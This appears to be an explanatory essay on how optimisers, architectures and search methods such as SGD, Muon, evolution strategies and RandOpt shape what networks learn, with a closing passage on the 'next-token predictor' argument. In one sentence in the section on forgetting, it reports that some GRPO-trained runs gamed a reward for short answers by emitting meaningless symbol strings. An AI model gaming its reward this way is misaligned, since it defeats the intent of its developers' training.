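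Their simplest case is an epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average time D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. Early data therefore reveal only this difference. For example, two settings that fit the early data equally well can have very different peaks:

| β (per day) | D (days) | Early growth rate | Share of people infected at the peak |
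|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.2 | 4.5% |

When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the search started.

They found the same problem in large networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines arbitrary details such as the starting weights. On ordinary test images, accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones.

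In another case, ten models for detecting eye disease differed only in some of their random starting weights. They performed similarly on images from the camera types in the training data, but varied more on images from a type not in that data. D'Amour and colleagues also trained 100 versions of BERT, a Google language model, to judge whether two sentences have similar meanings. All had similar accuracy, but some associated occupations with gender much more strongly than others.

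These failures differ from those caused by a misleading clue in the training data. If surgeons' ink marks predict skin cancer in the training photographs, any model that minimises the loss will use them, so every run should have the same defect. In an underspecified procedure, some runs have the defect and others do not, because solutions with and without it fit the training data equally well.

Still, the 50 image classifiers were far from arbitrary. Any two disagreed on only 16% of ordinary test images, although a network of that size could have fitted its training data while labelling new images in many other ways.

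### The volume hypothesis

According to the volume hypothesis, most weight settings that fit the training data also generalise, so almost any search will end at one that does, with little selection by the optimiser. *Volume* here means the share of all possible weight settings. In a network with N parameters, a valley twice as wide in every direction has 2ᴺ times the volume, as *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) explains, so modest differences in width produce enormous differences in volume.

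Researchers test the hypothesis with guess and check, which draws random weights until a setting fits the training data. In the two-weight example, if the weights come from a standard normal distribution, the settings that fit are centred on gradient descent's solution, (1, 2). Their predictions for the input (1, 0) average 1, the same as gradient descent's prediction, but the standard deviation is about 0.9, so a single guess may predict a value far from 1.

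Most settings could generalise if simple functions take up more room than complicated ones. A single unit already shows a slight imbalance. Suppose it has two inputs, each 1 or −1, and outputs the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where the three parameters are random numbers between −1 and 1. There are 16 ways to label the four possible inputs:

| Type of function | Number of functions | Probability of each |
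|---|---|---|
| Ignores both inputs | 2 | 1/12 |
| Depends on one input | 4 | 1/12 |
| Gives one input combination a different label from the other three | 8 | 1/16 |
| Parity | 2 | 0 |

The simplest functions appear whenever one parameter is larger than the other two combined. When a function needs only a few units of a large network, the weights of the unused units can take almost any value. As a result, vastly more parameter settings can produce that function than one that needs most of the units.

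In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), Mingard and colleagues found that the probability of a network with random weights computing a given function falls roughly exponentially as the function's complexity rises. This bias towards simple functions is strong enough to offset the exponentially greater number of complex ones. When the researchers moved the networks into a regime where the bias was weaker, the networks generalised worse.

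A short calculation connects this bias to generalisation. Suppose a random parameter setting computes the true function with probability p. A setting that is wrong on at least a fraction ε of inputs fits n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If p is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and ε is 5%, then with 1,500 examples, the settings that compute the true function take up about 2,000 times as much volume as all the settings that fit the examples but are wrong on at least 5% of inputs. The number of parameters affects this result only through p.

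Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a theorem of this kind for networks with continuous weights. Suppose a network of width W and depth D has weights drawn at random from all settings that fit n examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can explain the data, the large network's error is at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 2, wdWD is 200,000, while the large network has about ten million parameters. The guarantee still weakens as the large network gets wider.

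Such results depend on the data following a simple rule. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that large volumes of good solutions result from simplicity bias and are not a separate explanation of generalisation, because whether a solution generalises depends on the function it is supposed to match. If the labels are random, the parameter settings that fit them generalise no better than chance, however much volume they take up.

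### Simple forms in evolution

In biology, the map from genotypes (organisms' genetic sequences) to phenotypes (the forms or behaviours they produce) is similarly uneven. Many genotypes produce the same phenotype, and some phenotypes have far more genotypes than others. Random mutation therefore produces some phenotypes much more often than others, before selection acts.

Iain Johnston and colleagues argued in 2022 that evolution favours simple and symmetrical forms because they need fewer genetic instructions. Suppose a ring of identical proteins needs one kind of binding site, while an irregular cluster of the same size needs three. If each kind arises independently with a probability of one in a thousand, the ring has a one in a thousand chance of appearing and the cluster has a one in a billion chance. Selection cannot favour the cluster until it appears, and by then the ring may already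 have spread.

Johnston and colleagues found that simple structures are unusually common among protein clusters, RNA molecules and the outputs of a model of gene regulation. The protein data alone do not rule out that symmetrical clusters are common because they are more stable or useful. But in simulations that rewarded self-assembling clusters for size, not symmetry, evolution still produced mostly symmetrical ones.

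The parallel with networks is closest when they are trained by guess and check, which is as undirected as mutation. Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, so the volumes alone do not determine where it ends.

### Guess and check against gradient descent

Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues, who proposed the volume hypothesis, reported that guess and check generalised about as well as SGD. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) traced this result to the starting weights. They used each method to collect 2,000 networks that fitted all 16 training images of handwritten zeros and sevens.

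| Method | Average accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD from the large starting weights that Chiang and colleagues used | 83.6% |
| SGD from standard, smaller starting weights | 96.3% |

Large starting weights give confident outputs, so the loss and its gradient become tiny once the network classifies the training images correctly. SGD then almost stops, close to the first solution it finds. With smaller starting weights, SGD keeps moving the boundary between the two classes away from the training images. Smaller weights do not help guess and check, because rescaling a layer in these networks does not change which class gets the higher score.

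Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted every training image, but SGD improved their test accuracy in almost every case. The best solutions therefore took up only a small part of the volume of weight space that fits the training images.

Sixteen images are very few, and the cost of guess and check rises exponentially with the number of examples. Pakman and colleagues reached 600 images by estimating volumes instead of guessing. They used a random walk through the weight settings that becomes less and less likely to return to accuracy levels it has visited often. The penalty needed to make all levels equally common shows how many settings there are at each. Their networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either 1 or −1. For the smallest network, trained on handwritten digits, the results were:

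| Training images | Typical setting that fits | Gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap also shrank in most of their other comparisons, and they conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce. But some of this shrinkage is expected as both methods approach 100% accuracy. In the table, the typical setting makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On a second set of images, of clothing, the ratio for the same network fell from 1.7 to 1.4, so the evidence that the advantage vanishes with more data is mixed.

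Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, found cases where the answer can be proved. They studied matrix factorisation, in which a network reconstructs a table of numbers from a few measurements by multiplying several matrices of weights. The true table has low rank, meaning that its rows are combinations of only a few patterns. For example, suppose a 2 × 2 table has rank one, its top row is (1, 2) and its bottom row starts with 2. The bottom row must be a multiple of the top row, so the missing number is 4.

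As the network gets wider, guess and check provably becomes no better than drawing random weights and ignoring the measurements. In a very wide linear network with random weights, the numbers in the table are nearly independent, so three of them give almost no information about the fourth. Earlier theorems show that gradient descent generalises well in such problems.

Depth has the opposite effect. Alexander and colleagues proved that in linear networks with suitably scaled weights, guess and check improves with depth until it generalises perfectly. A product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one, so most weight settings of a deep linear network already compute a simple table.

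The experiments do not agree with these theorems, or with each other, about the effects of size on guess and check:

| Source | Setting | Wider networks | Deeper networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander and colleagues | Matrix factorisation | Worse, down to chance | Better, up to perfect |
| Peleg and Hein | Two classes, up to 32 images | About the same | Worse |
| Pakman and colleagues | Ten classes, up to 600 images, weights of 1 or −1 | Usually slightly better | Mixed |

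The architecture's influence on which solution training finds evidently depends on the architecture itself, the task and the amount of data. The volume hypothesis is therefore not a general law of neural networks, although simplicity bias in the architecture is real.

### What the optimiser contributes

Pascanu and colleagues argue that the optimiser deserves as much attention as the architecture, because it limits which solutions a network can reach in practice. They point out that some benefits usually credited to a network's size depend on local search. A larger network has more minima, so one is more likely to lie near the small starting weights, and gradient descent tends to stop there. A method that took huge steps would not benefit from having a minimum nearby.

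Networks often lose an earlier skill when they learn a new one. In one experiment, a small network was trained on three versions of a handwritten-digit task in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently. The network forgot less with Shampoo, an optimiser that takes account of interactions between weights, than with SGD or AdamW, even from the same starting weights.

For classifiers, theorists can describe some of these preferences exactly. With the usual losses, a network that classifies every training example correctly can always reduce its loss further by scaling up its weights. The weights therefore grow without limit, and only their direction settles. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, showed that this direction tends to give a large margin, which is the score of the least certain training example divided by the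 size of the weights. As in the two-weight example, each optimiser has its own measure of size:

- For gradient descent, it is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.
- For Adam, it is the largest single weight.
- For Muon, it is the most that any weight matrix can stretch its input.

This difference can change how a classifier labels a new input. Suppose a classifier has two weights and one training example, the input (1, 2) with a positive label. The largest margin lies in the direction (1, 2) for gradient descent and (1, 1) for Adam. For the new input (3, −2), the first gives a score of 3 − 4 = −1 and the second gives 3 − 2 = 1, so they assign it opposite labels. Gronich and Vardi's theorems assume smooth networks, shrinking learning rates and weights whose direction converges. They guarantee only that the solution meets the local conditions for a maximum margin, so another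 solution could have a larger one.

Muon learns in a different order from gradient descent. It evens out its updates across directions, so a gradient matrix of [10, 0; 0, 1] becomes [1, 0; 0, 1]. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) argues that this removes a useful bias towards simple solutions.

Suppose a network with two linear layers has to learn two features, with strengths s = 4 and s = 1. It represents each feature as a product uv of two weights, and the loss for each is ½(s − uv)². Near zero, gradient descent makes each pair of weights grow exponentially at a rate of s. If both products start at 0.0001, the stronger feature is 99% learned before the weaker one reaches 1%. The network therefore passes through a simple solution with only the stronger feature before it learns the weaker one. A simplified version of the Muon optimiser increases all four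 weights at the same speed, so it learns both features together and finishes the weaker one first.

Dragutinović and colleagues tested the consequences on a network with seven sources of input and seven outputs. The correct mapping was the same for all 49 combinations, but training covered only 14 of them. Networks trained with SGD and with simplified Muon both fitted the training data perfectly. The SGD network also gave the right answers for the other 35, while the simplified Muon network had memorised the combinations it was trained on. The SGD network learned the shared structure because that was the strongest pattern in the data.

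A preference for the strongest pattern can also be harmful. In another experiment, each image of a handwritten digit had an extra pixel whose position revealed the digit. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied mainly on the digit's shape for longer than Muon did, and reached higher accuracy on images without the pixel. Muon was more accurate on those images when the pixel was bright enough to be a stronger feature than the shape.

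*How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (Stupariu and Manolache, 2026) compares Muon with Adam on recognising three-dimensional shapes. Muon raised accuracy by 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points across three architectures, and by similar amounts on corrupted shapes. On some molecular tasks, it was no better or worse. No optimiser's bias is best for all data, because each bias helps only when the solutions it favours resemble the true one.

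The optimiser can also influence the solution more than the random seed does. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) used SGD, Adam and Muon to train networks to forecast how much share prices would fluctuate. They compared pairs of optimisers that started from identical weights and received the data in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the two optimisers' forecasts differed 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as those from repeated runs of either optimiser. The typical size of their errors was almost the same. When the forecasts were used to build investment portfolios, the amount of trading varied by up to 58% between portfolios with similar risk-adjusted returns before trading costs.

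## Whether different optimisers produce the same system

The optimisers behind the diverging share-price forecasts all follow gradients, but search methods can differ much more than these do. People can breed networks by choosing the ones whose output they like, and evolution strategies can train a language model without computing any gradient. Several research groups have compared such methods with gradient training on the same task. Even when the networks perform equally well, they can differ in how they compute their answers and in how training affected their other abilities.

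### One skull, two networks

Picbreeder was a website, launched in 2008, where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents of the next 15. A small neural network drew each picture, computing each pixel's colour from its position and distance from the centre. Breeding changed the weights at random and occasionally added units or connections, so the networks started small and grew. Visitors could publish a picture, and others could continue breeding from it. Nobody set a target, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

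In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to draw the same skull. They rearranged the bred network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed, replaced its weights with random ones, and ran 100,000 steps of gradient training. They call this SGD, but every step used all the pixels, so there was no sampling noise. The new skull looks identical to the old one. Because the two networks share an architecture, training could in principle have reached the bred network's weights.

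These networks are unusually easy to inspect because the complete behaviour of each one can be shown as a single picture, as can the activity of each hidden unit across all pixel positions. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, none of the 12 layers before the output shows this symmetry.

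The main test was to change one weight at a time, which can show how a network produces its picture. Suppose a simpler network draws two eyes, at x = −1 and x = 1. It could compute the distance |x| and draw an eye of brightness w wherever that distance is 1. Or it could draw the left eye with brightness w₁ and the right eye with brightness w₂, where both weights happen to equal w. The pictures are the same, but halving w dims both eyes, while halving w₁ dims only the left one.

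In the bred skull, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made an eye wink. Most changes kept the face symmetrical. In the trained skull, almost every change broke the symmetry and distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple. Changing a single weight in the bred apple swung the stem from side to side, whereas weights that changed the trained apple's size also changed its stem.

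They call the trained network's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate pieces do what one piece could do. For example, a different piece draws each half of a face. It is entangled because features that should be independent change together.

Kumar and colleagues also examined the main patterns of variation across each layer and changed groups of weights in random directions, because the trained network might have the same orderly features spread across combinations of units, where looking at individual units and weights would miss them. The trained network's skull image still lost its shape, while the bred network's still changed in an orderly way. The disorder also remained when they trained networks of ordinary rectified linear units.

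The experiment shows that networks with identical behaviour can have very different internals. It does not show that gradients cause the disorder, because the breeding differed from the training in several other ways. In the breeding, people did the selecting, the network grew, and there was no target. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry between the 20th and 36th steps, long before anything resembled a skull, and later changes built on it. Gradient training instead aimed for the final picture from the start.

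A 2011 experiment by Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley suggests that the target matters more than the gradient. They used Picbreeder's breeding algorithm but replaced the human visitors with an automatic score for resemblance to an existing Picbreeder image. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the networks behind the original images.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, including Kumar, 2026) adds another case. The researchers rebuilt Picbreeder and had vision-language models, which process images as well as text, choose the parents. The instructions asked for pictures of familiar objects but set no target image. One run produced a skull, cruder than the original. When the researchers changed the weights of the network that generated it, the picture changed fairly smoothly and mostly still looked like a skull, but no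 single weight neatly controlled the mouth or an eye.

| What guided the search | Target picture | Architecture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's choices | None | Grew | Orderly, with weights that control single features |
| A vision-language model's choices | None | Grew | Fairly smooth changes, but no clean control of features |
| Automatic score for resemblance | Fixed | Grew | More units and connections than the bred original |
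| Gradient of the error | Fixed | Fixed | Most weight changes break the symmetry |

No two rows differ only in the use of gradients. The intermediate result in the second row is also a single skull, and its crudeness may affect how it responds to changes.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models also have fractured representations, and that this limits creativity and further learning. One of their examples is GPT-3, which correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got the total wrong every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 gets such sums right. By their own argument, correct answers don't rule out fractured representations, since the trained skull network is also correct at every pixel. But that network is trained on every possible input, so it doesn't need to generalise, whereas a language model does. Kumar and colleagues also did not test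 whether the trained skull network is harder to retrain.

### Evolution strategies against reinforcement learning

Language models allow a closer comparison, because both methods can start from the same pretrained network and optimise the same reward. The usual gradient method is now Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which works like the earlier example with four attempts at one problem. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), usually needs a second network to estimate the expected reward.

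In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used ES to train all the weights of models with up to eight billion parameters. Their main task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. All methods evaluated the same total number of training examples. The table gives accuracy for four of the seven models, and the GRPO results are from the better of two settings.

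| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

The smallest Qwen model almost never solved a problem, which left GRPO on a plateau. Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES can escape the plateau because it alters the model itself, and some altered models may succeed where the original fails.

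In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did not find the same advantage. They compared the methods on two small models and four tasks, and GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight cases. The lead was usually about four percentage points or less, but it was 22 points on Countdown with a Llama model. On Countdown with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, they measured 56.4% for GRPO and 53.0% for ES, whereas Qiu and colleagues had reported 14.8% and 37.3% for the same model. Gaps this large must come mostly from implementation, settings or scoring, so the two studies do not establish which method is more accurate in general.

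Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) looked beyond accuracy in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*. They trained a Qwen model with four billion parameters on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry questions and yes-or-no reading comprehension. When they trained a fresh copy for each task, the accuracies were similar:

| Task | Before | GRPO | ES, 100 steps | ES, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
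| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| Reading comprehension | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

ES used about 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO for 100 steps and 11 times as much for 300, so the higher scores in the last column do not show that it is more efficient.

They then trained one model on all four tasks in turn, with 100 ES steps per task. After each task, they measured how far the weights had moved from the original network and tested the model on MMLU, a general knowledge exam that was not part of the training.

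| Latest training task | Distance moved, ES | Distance moved, GRPO | MMLU, ES | MMLU, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Countdown | 87.3 | 1.00 | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| Mathematics | 122.8 | 1.15 | 76.2% | 77.5% |
| Chemistry | 150.0 | 1.65 | 74.6% | 78.0% |
| Reading comprehension | 173.0 | 1.84 | 73.8% | 78.3% |

ES moved the weights about 90 times as far as GRPO did. It changed nearly all of them, while GRPO barely changed about 88%. The two changes were almost exactly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.0001.

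Yet when Hoy and colleagues mixed the two sets of weights in three different proportions, the mixtures performed about as well as the originals or better, so they found no barrier of poor performance between the two solutions. This is less surprising than it would be for networks with different random starts, because both solutions started from the same pretrained model.

### Most of the ES update is a random walk

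Hoy and colleagues explain these measurements with a short calculation. In a very large network, most directions of change barely affect the reward for a given task. ES still moves along them because it averages too few random vectors for their components in those directions to cancel completely.

In one step, ES changes each weight by (α/N)ΣZᵢεᵢ, where N is the number of variants, α is the learning rate, εᵢ is the noise added to that weight in variant i, and Zᵢ is the variant's reward, rescaled so that the rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose the weight has no effect on the reward.

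- The values Zᵢ are then unrelated to the noise, and their squares add up to N, so the sum ΣZᵢεᵢ has a variance of N.
- Multiplying by α/N gives the weight a random change with a variance of α²/N.
- These variances add up over T steps and d weights, so the expected squared distance is α²Td/N.

For this model, α was 0.00075, N was 30 and d was about 4.02 billion. The formula gives a distance of 86.8 after 100 steps and 173.7 after 400 steps. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. In a longer run of 500 steps, the squared distance grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of steps, at a rate within 4% of the prediction for both this model and a Llama model.

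The useful movement is tiny by comparison. On a uniform slope, the average ES step along the gradient is at most α long, which adds up to no more than 0.075 over 100 steps. The large random part explains why the ES and GRPO changes are nearly perpendicular. Thirty variants can be enough to train billions of weights because errors in directions that do not affect the reward do not harm performance on the task.

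The ratio of 90 therefore depends on how many variants ES uses. With 100 times as many, the random drift would be a tenth as long. The close fit is also weak evidence about how ES learned the tasks, because the drift would account for most of the distance whatever happened in the few directions that matter for the tasks.

Versions of ES can also behave differently from one another. EGGROLL saves computation by using the product of two random vectors as the noise for each weight matrix. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) prove that its average step, unlike that of ordinary ES, need not follow the gradient of any objective. They construct a case in which the search moves away from a strict local maximum. On quadratic objectives, however, the average step equals the gradient, and their own variant of EGGROLL successfully trained models with up to 14 billion parameters.

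### Does ES cause forgetting?

Qiu and colleagues had found signs that ES preserves a model's other behaviour better than GRPO does. They rewarded a model for giving short answers, then used KL divergence to measure how far its output probabilities had moved from the original model's. At similar rewards, the divergence was 0.27 for ES and 0.86 for GRPO without a divergence penalty. Some GRPO runs, but no ES runs, exploited the reward by producing short strings of meaningless symbols. But the result depended on the settings used for ES. When the researchers raised its noise and learning rate by half, its divergence rose to 0.81 and its reward rose slightly.

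Abdi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They trained a Qwen model on Countdown and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday description. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable under GRPO but fell by about 10% from its best level under ES. Countdown accuracy under ES was close to its peak after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling. They attribute this forgetting to the size and spread of ES's weight changes, which were about 1,000 times larger than GRPO's. Their evidence for forgetting comes from one model and one benchmark.

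The random-walk account can reconcile much of this. The weights keep drifting after the reward stops improving, and a direction that has little effect on Countdown performance may still affect the model's other abilities. Hoy and colleagues found that moving the weights along the ES direction harmed other abilities about as much as moving them in a random direction. When they trained the model on the four tasks in turn with 300 ES steps each, it lost much of its accuracy on earlier tasks. With 100 steps each, it was more stable, although Countdown accuracy still fell from 74.5% to 64.9% on average by the end.

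How far the weights move does not by itself predict the damage. After the Countdown stage, ES had moved the weights 87 times as far as GRPO, and both models scored 77.0% on MMLU. The ES model fell behind only as its weights moved further. It ended up losing 3.7 points, or about 520 of the exam's 14,042 questions, which is too many to be chance variation in the questions. ES did better on IFEval, a test of following instructions, gaining 2.2 points while GRPO lost 1.3. But IFEval has only 541 prompts, so these changes represent about 12 and 7 prompts and could easily be luck.

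The side effects also varied between runs. For each run, Hoy and colleagues divided the change in the model's outputs on the three other tasks by the change on the task being trained. This ratio averaged 0.53 for ES and 0.23 for GRPO, but the standard deviation across the three ES runs was 0.41. The evidence suggests that ES carries a greater risk of forgetting at these settings, especially in long runs, not that training without gradients always causes a fixed amount of forgetting.

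### Are pretrained networks surrounded by experts?

If most directions are harmless, a search may not need repeated steps. Gan and Isola (2026) argue in *Neural Thickets* that large pretrained models are densely surrounded by altered versions that are better at particular tasks. They added random noise to the weights of Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the share of variants that beat the original rose with model size.

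Guess and check might work well after pretraining. RandOpt creates up to 5,000 random variants of a pretrained model, scores them on a small set of problems, keeps the best 50, and combines their answers to each new problem by voting. In most of the reported tests, it matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES with the same amount of training computation.

They reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. Without pretraining, small random changes to the weights hardly affected its predictions. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, such changes produced many different continuations, including some that did well when the network was tested on straight lines. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network already performed almost perfectly on that test, so the changes could not improve it.

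Gan and Isola also describe the variants as specialists, because a variant's rank on one task predicted its rank on another less well as models grew. But uncorrelated ranks are weak evidence of expertise, since luck would also produce them. They acknowledge that the comparison with PPO and GRPO is also weakened because RandOpt combined 50 answers per question, while the models trained with those methods gave one. They also attribute part of the gain to better formatting of answers.

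Voting can raise accuracy a great deal even when no variant is an expert. Suppose each variant independently gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. The most common answer among 50 variants is then right more than 99% of the time.

In October 2026, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues tested this explanation in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*. They reproduced the gains and then looked for the smallest change that would still produce them. Adding noise to one component of a single block recovered at least 85% of the improvement on Countdown. They then left every weight unchanged and added a random bias to the score of each token in the model's vocabulary, so each "variant" was the same network with a fixed preference for some tokens over others. Selection and voting worked as before.

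The table gives their results for a model with seven billion parameters. There were 5,000 candidates for random weight changes and 1,000 for output biases. The last column shows results from ordinary random sampling from the unchanged model, with 50 votes and no selection.

| Task | One answer, unchanged model | Random weight changes | Random output biases | Sampling and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
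| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| USPTO (classifying chemical reactions) | 28.6% | 42.6% | 42.7% | 36.3% |

With 5,000 candidates for both methods, the difference between weight changes and output biases was not statistically significant in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Each method was significantly better in three of the other six. The mathematical reason Dufour and colleagues give for the similarity is that a small change to the weights affects the answer mainly by shifting the output scores.

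Selection helped most with weaker models, where many candidates are unreliable. It can also favour a crude strategy, as on the chemistry task, where the output biases scored highly partly by making the model choose the most common reaction class more often. When every class counted equally, the output biases scored 26.7%, below the 29.7% for the weight changes.

These results weaken RandOpt's scores as evidence for nearby experts, because an unchanged network can get the same scores. Some variants could still have useful new abilities, as Dufour and colleagues acknowledge. A more direct test would be to check whether a single selected variant solves new problems that the original model fails to solve even after many attempts.

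Gan and Isola conclude that the choice of adaptation method hardly matters once a model has strong pretraining. In these experiments, that is roughly true of scores on the target tasks but less true of the methods' other effects. Removing a fixed output bias restores the original model exactly, whereas 400 steps of ES lowered the general-knowledge scores of Hoy and colleagues' model by several points, a loss that GRPO avoided.

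## Whether a trained network is "just" a next-token predictor

Two networks can draw the same skull in different ways, so a network's outputs do not reveal how it computes them. Critics of language models often argue as if they did. They describe a language model as "just" a next-token predictor and conclude that it cannot reason, plan or understand. The argument has three premises:

1. Developers produced the system only by adjusting its weights to predict text.
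2. Such a process yields only statistical associations between pieces of text.
3. A system that has only statistical associations cannot reason, plan or understand.

### The case for "just"

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defended a version of the second premise in 2020. They argued that meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, such as a speaker's intentions. Text contains only the words, so a system trained on text alone has nothing to learn the relation from. They imagined an octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate one islander's messages. It can make small talk, but when the other islander asks how to fight off a bear with sticks, it cannot give useful advice. Bender and other colleagues later called language models "stochastic parrots", which string words together "without any reference to meaning". Current models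 give sensible answers to requests like the islander's, so the octopus example no longer predicts how models behave, although the claim about meaning could still be true.

*Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel, 2026) takes a similar view of neural networks in general, describing them as statistical models that "can only but provide correlations". The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, quoted in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024), accepts next-token prediction as "an engineering fact", but adds that it is sufficient for solving reasoning problems that are new to the model.

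Memorisation gives critics another reason to call a trained network "just" a next-token predictor. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now nicknamed Blockhead, that converses like an adult by looking up each reply in an enormous table written in advance. Most philosophers agree that it would not be intelligent, however good its replies. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) takes seriously the possibility that a language model works this way, since networks can memorise huge numbers of random labels and the training text contains many questions with their answers. The paper treats this possibility as a null hypothesis to test against evidence, and argues that language models are more than Blockheads.

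### Post-training and changes of function

The first premise is false for chatbots, because post-training also rewards whole responses for being correct or helpful. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that this changes what the system is. On their view, a language model refined to answer questions is like Play-Doh, which was first a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers began to improve it as one, with new colours and moulds. WD-40, by contrast, is still a water displacer, although many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers never refined the basic product for that purpose.

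This corrects the label but barely weakens the argument. A critic can add reward to the first premise and claim that it, too, produces only associations. The argument also applies unchanged to a pretrained model that has had no post-training. The WD-40 example is a stronger objection, because WD-40 lubricates well whatever its official function, and calling it "just" a water displacer does not limit what else it can do.

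### Two meanings of "statistical"

The other two premises use the phrase "statistical association", which can mean two things. In a broad sense, any system that assigns suitable probabilities to the next token has learned a statistical association. Suppose the text is "357 + 486 =". One system looks up the answer in a table with 810,000 entries, one for every pair of three-digit numbers. Another adds the digits from right to left and carries. If both give the correct answer a probability of 1, they have the same cross-entropy loss, although only the second performs addition. In this broad sense, the second premise is true but the third is false, because the association may result from a calculation.

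In a narrow sense, statistical association means something like the lookup table, or a record of which words tend to occur together. This makes the third premise more plausible, but the second premise becomes a claim about what training produces inside the network. We cannot determine whether that claim is true from the training objective, because the loss depends only on the probabilities and not on how the network computed them.

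Millière and Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the argument that a system cannot have some ability because its operations can also be described in simpler, less impressive terms, such as linear algebra or next-token prediction. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is just hammers striking strings, and a brain could not think because it is just neurons firing. The inference is valid only with evidence that nothing fitting the simpler description could have the ability.

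A bigram model predicts each word from the previous word alone. In "The keys to the old cabinet", the next word should be "are", but the model has access only to "cabinet", and it would make the same prediction if the sentence began with "The key". Training cannot fix this, so "it is just a bigram model" is a good argument that its abilities are limited. The argument doesn't carry over to "it is just a next-token predictor", because that term describes only the form of the output and not what information the system can use.

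Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that calling a model "just" a next-token predictor leaves out explanations. A model trained on questions about baseball and one trained on baking advice both predict tokens, so the description does not explain why the first cannot say how to whisk an egg. They compare the description to the gene's-eye view of evolution, which treats genes as the only units of selection and so neglects how genomes and organisms are organised. The baseball example shows that the description is incomplete, but someone who defends it could complete it by mentioning the training data. Grzankowski and colleagues also cite attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens, as a sign that models contain higher-level structure. But attention heads are present before training, so evidence of what a model has learned has to come from what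 the heads do after training.

### Scott Alexander's comparison with humans

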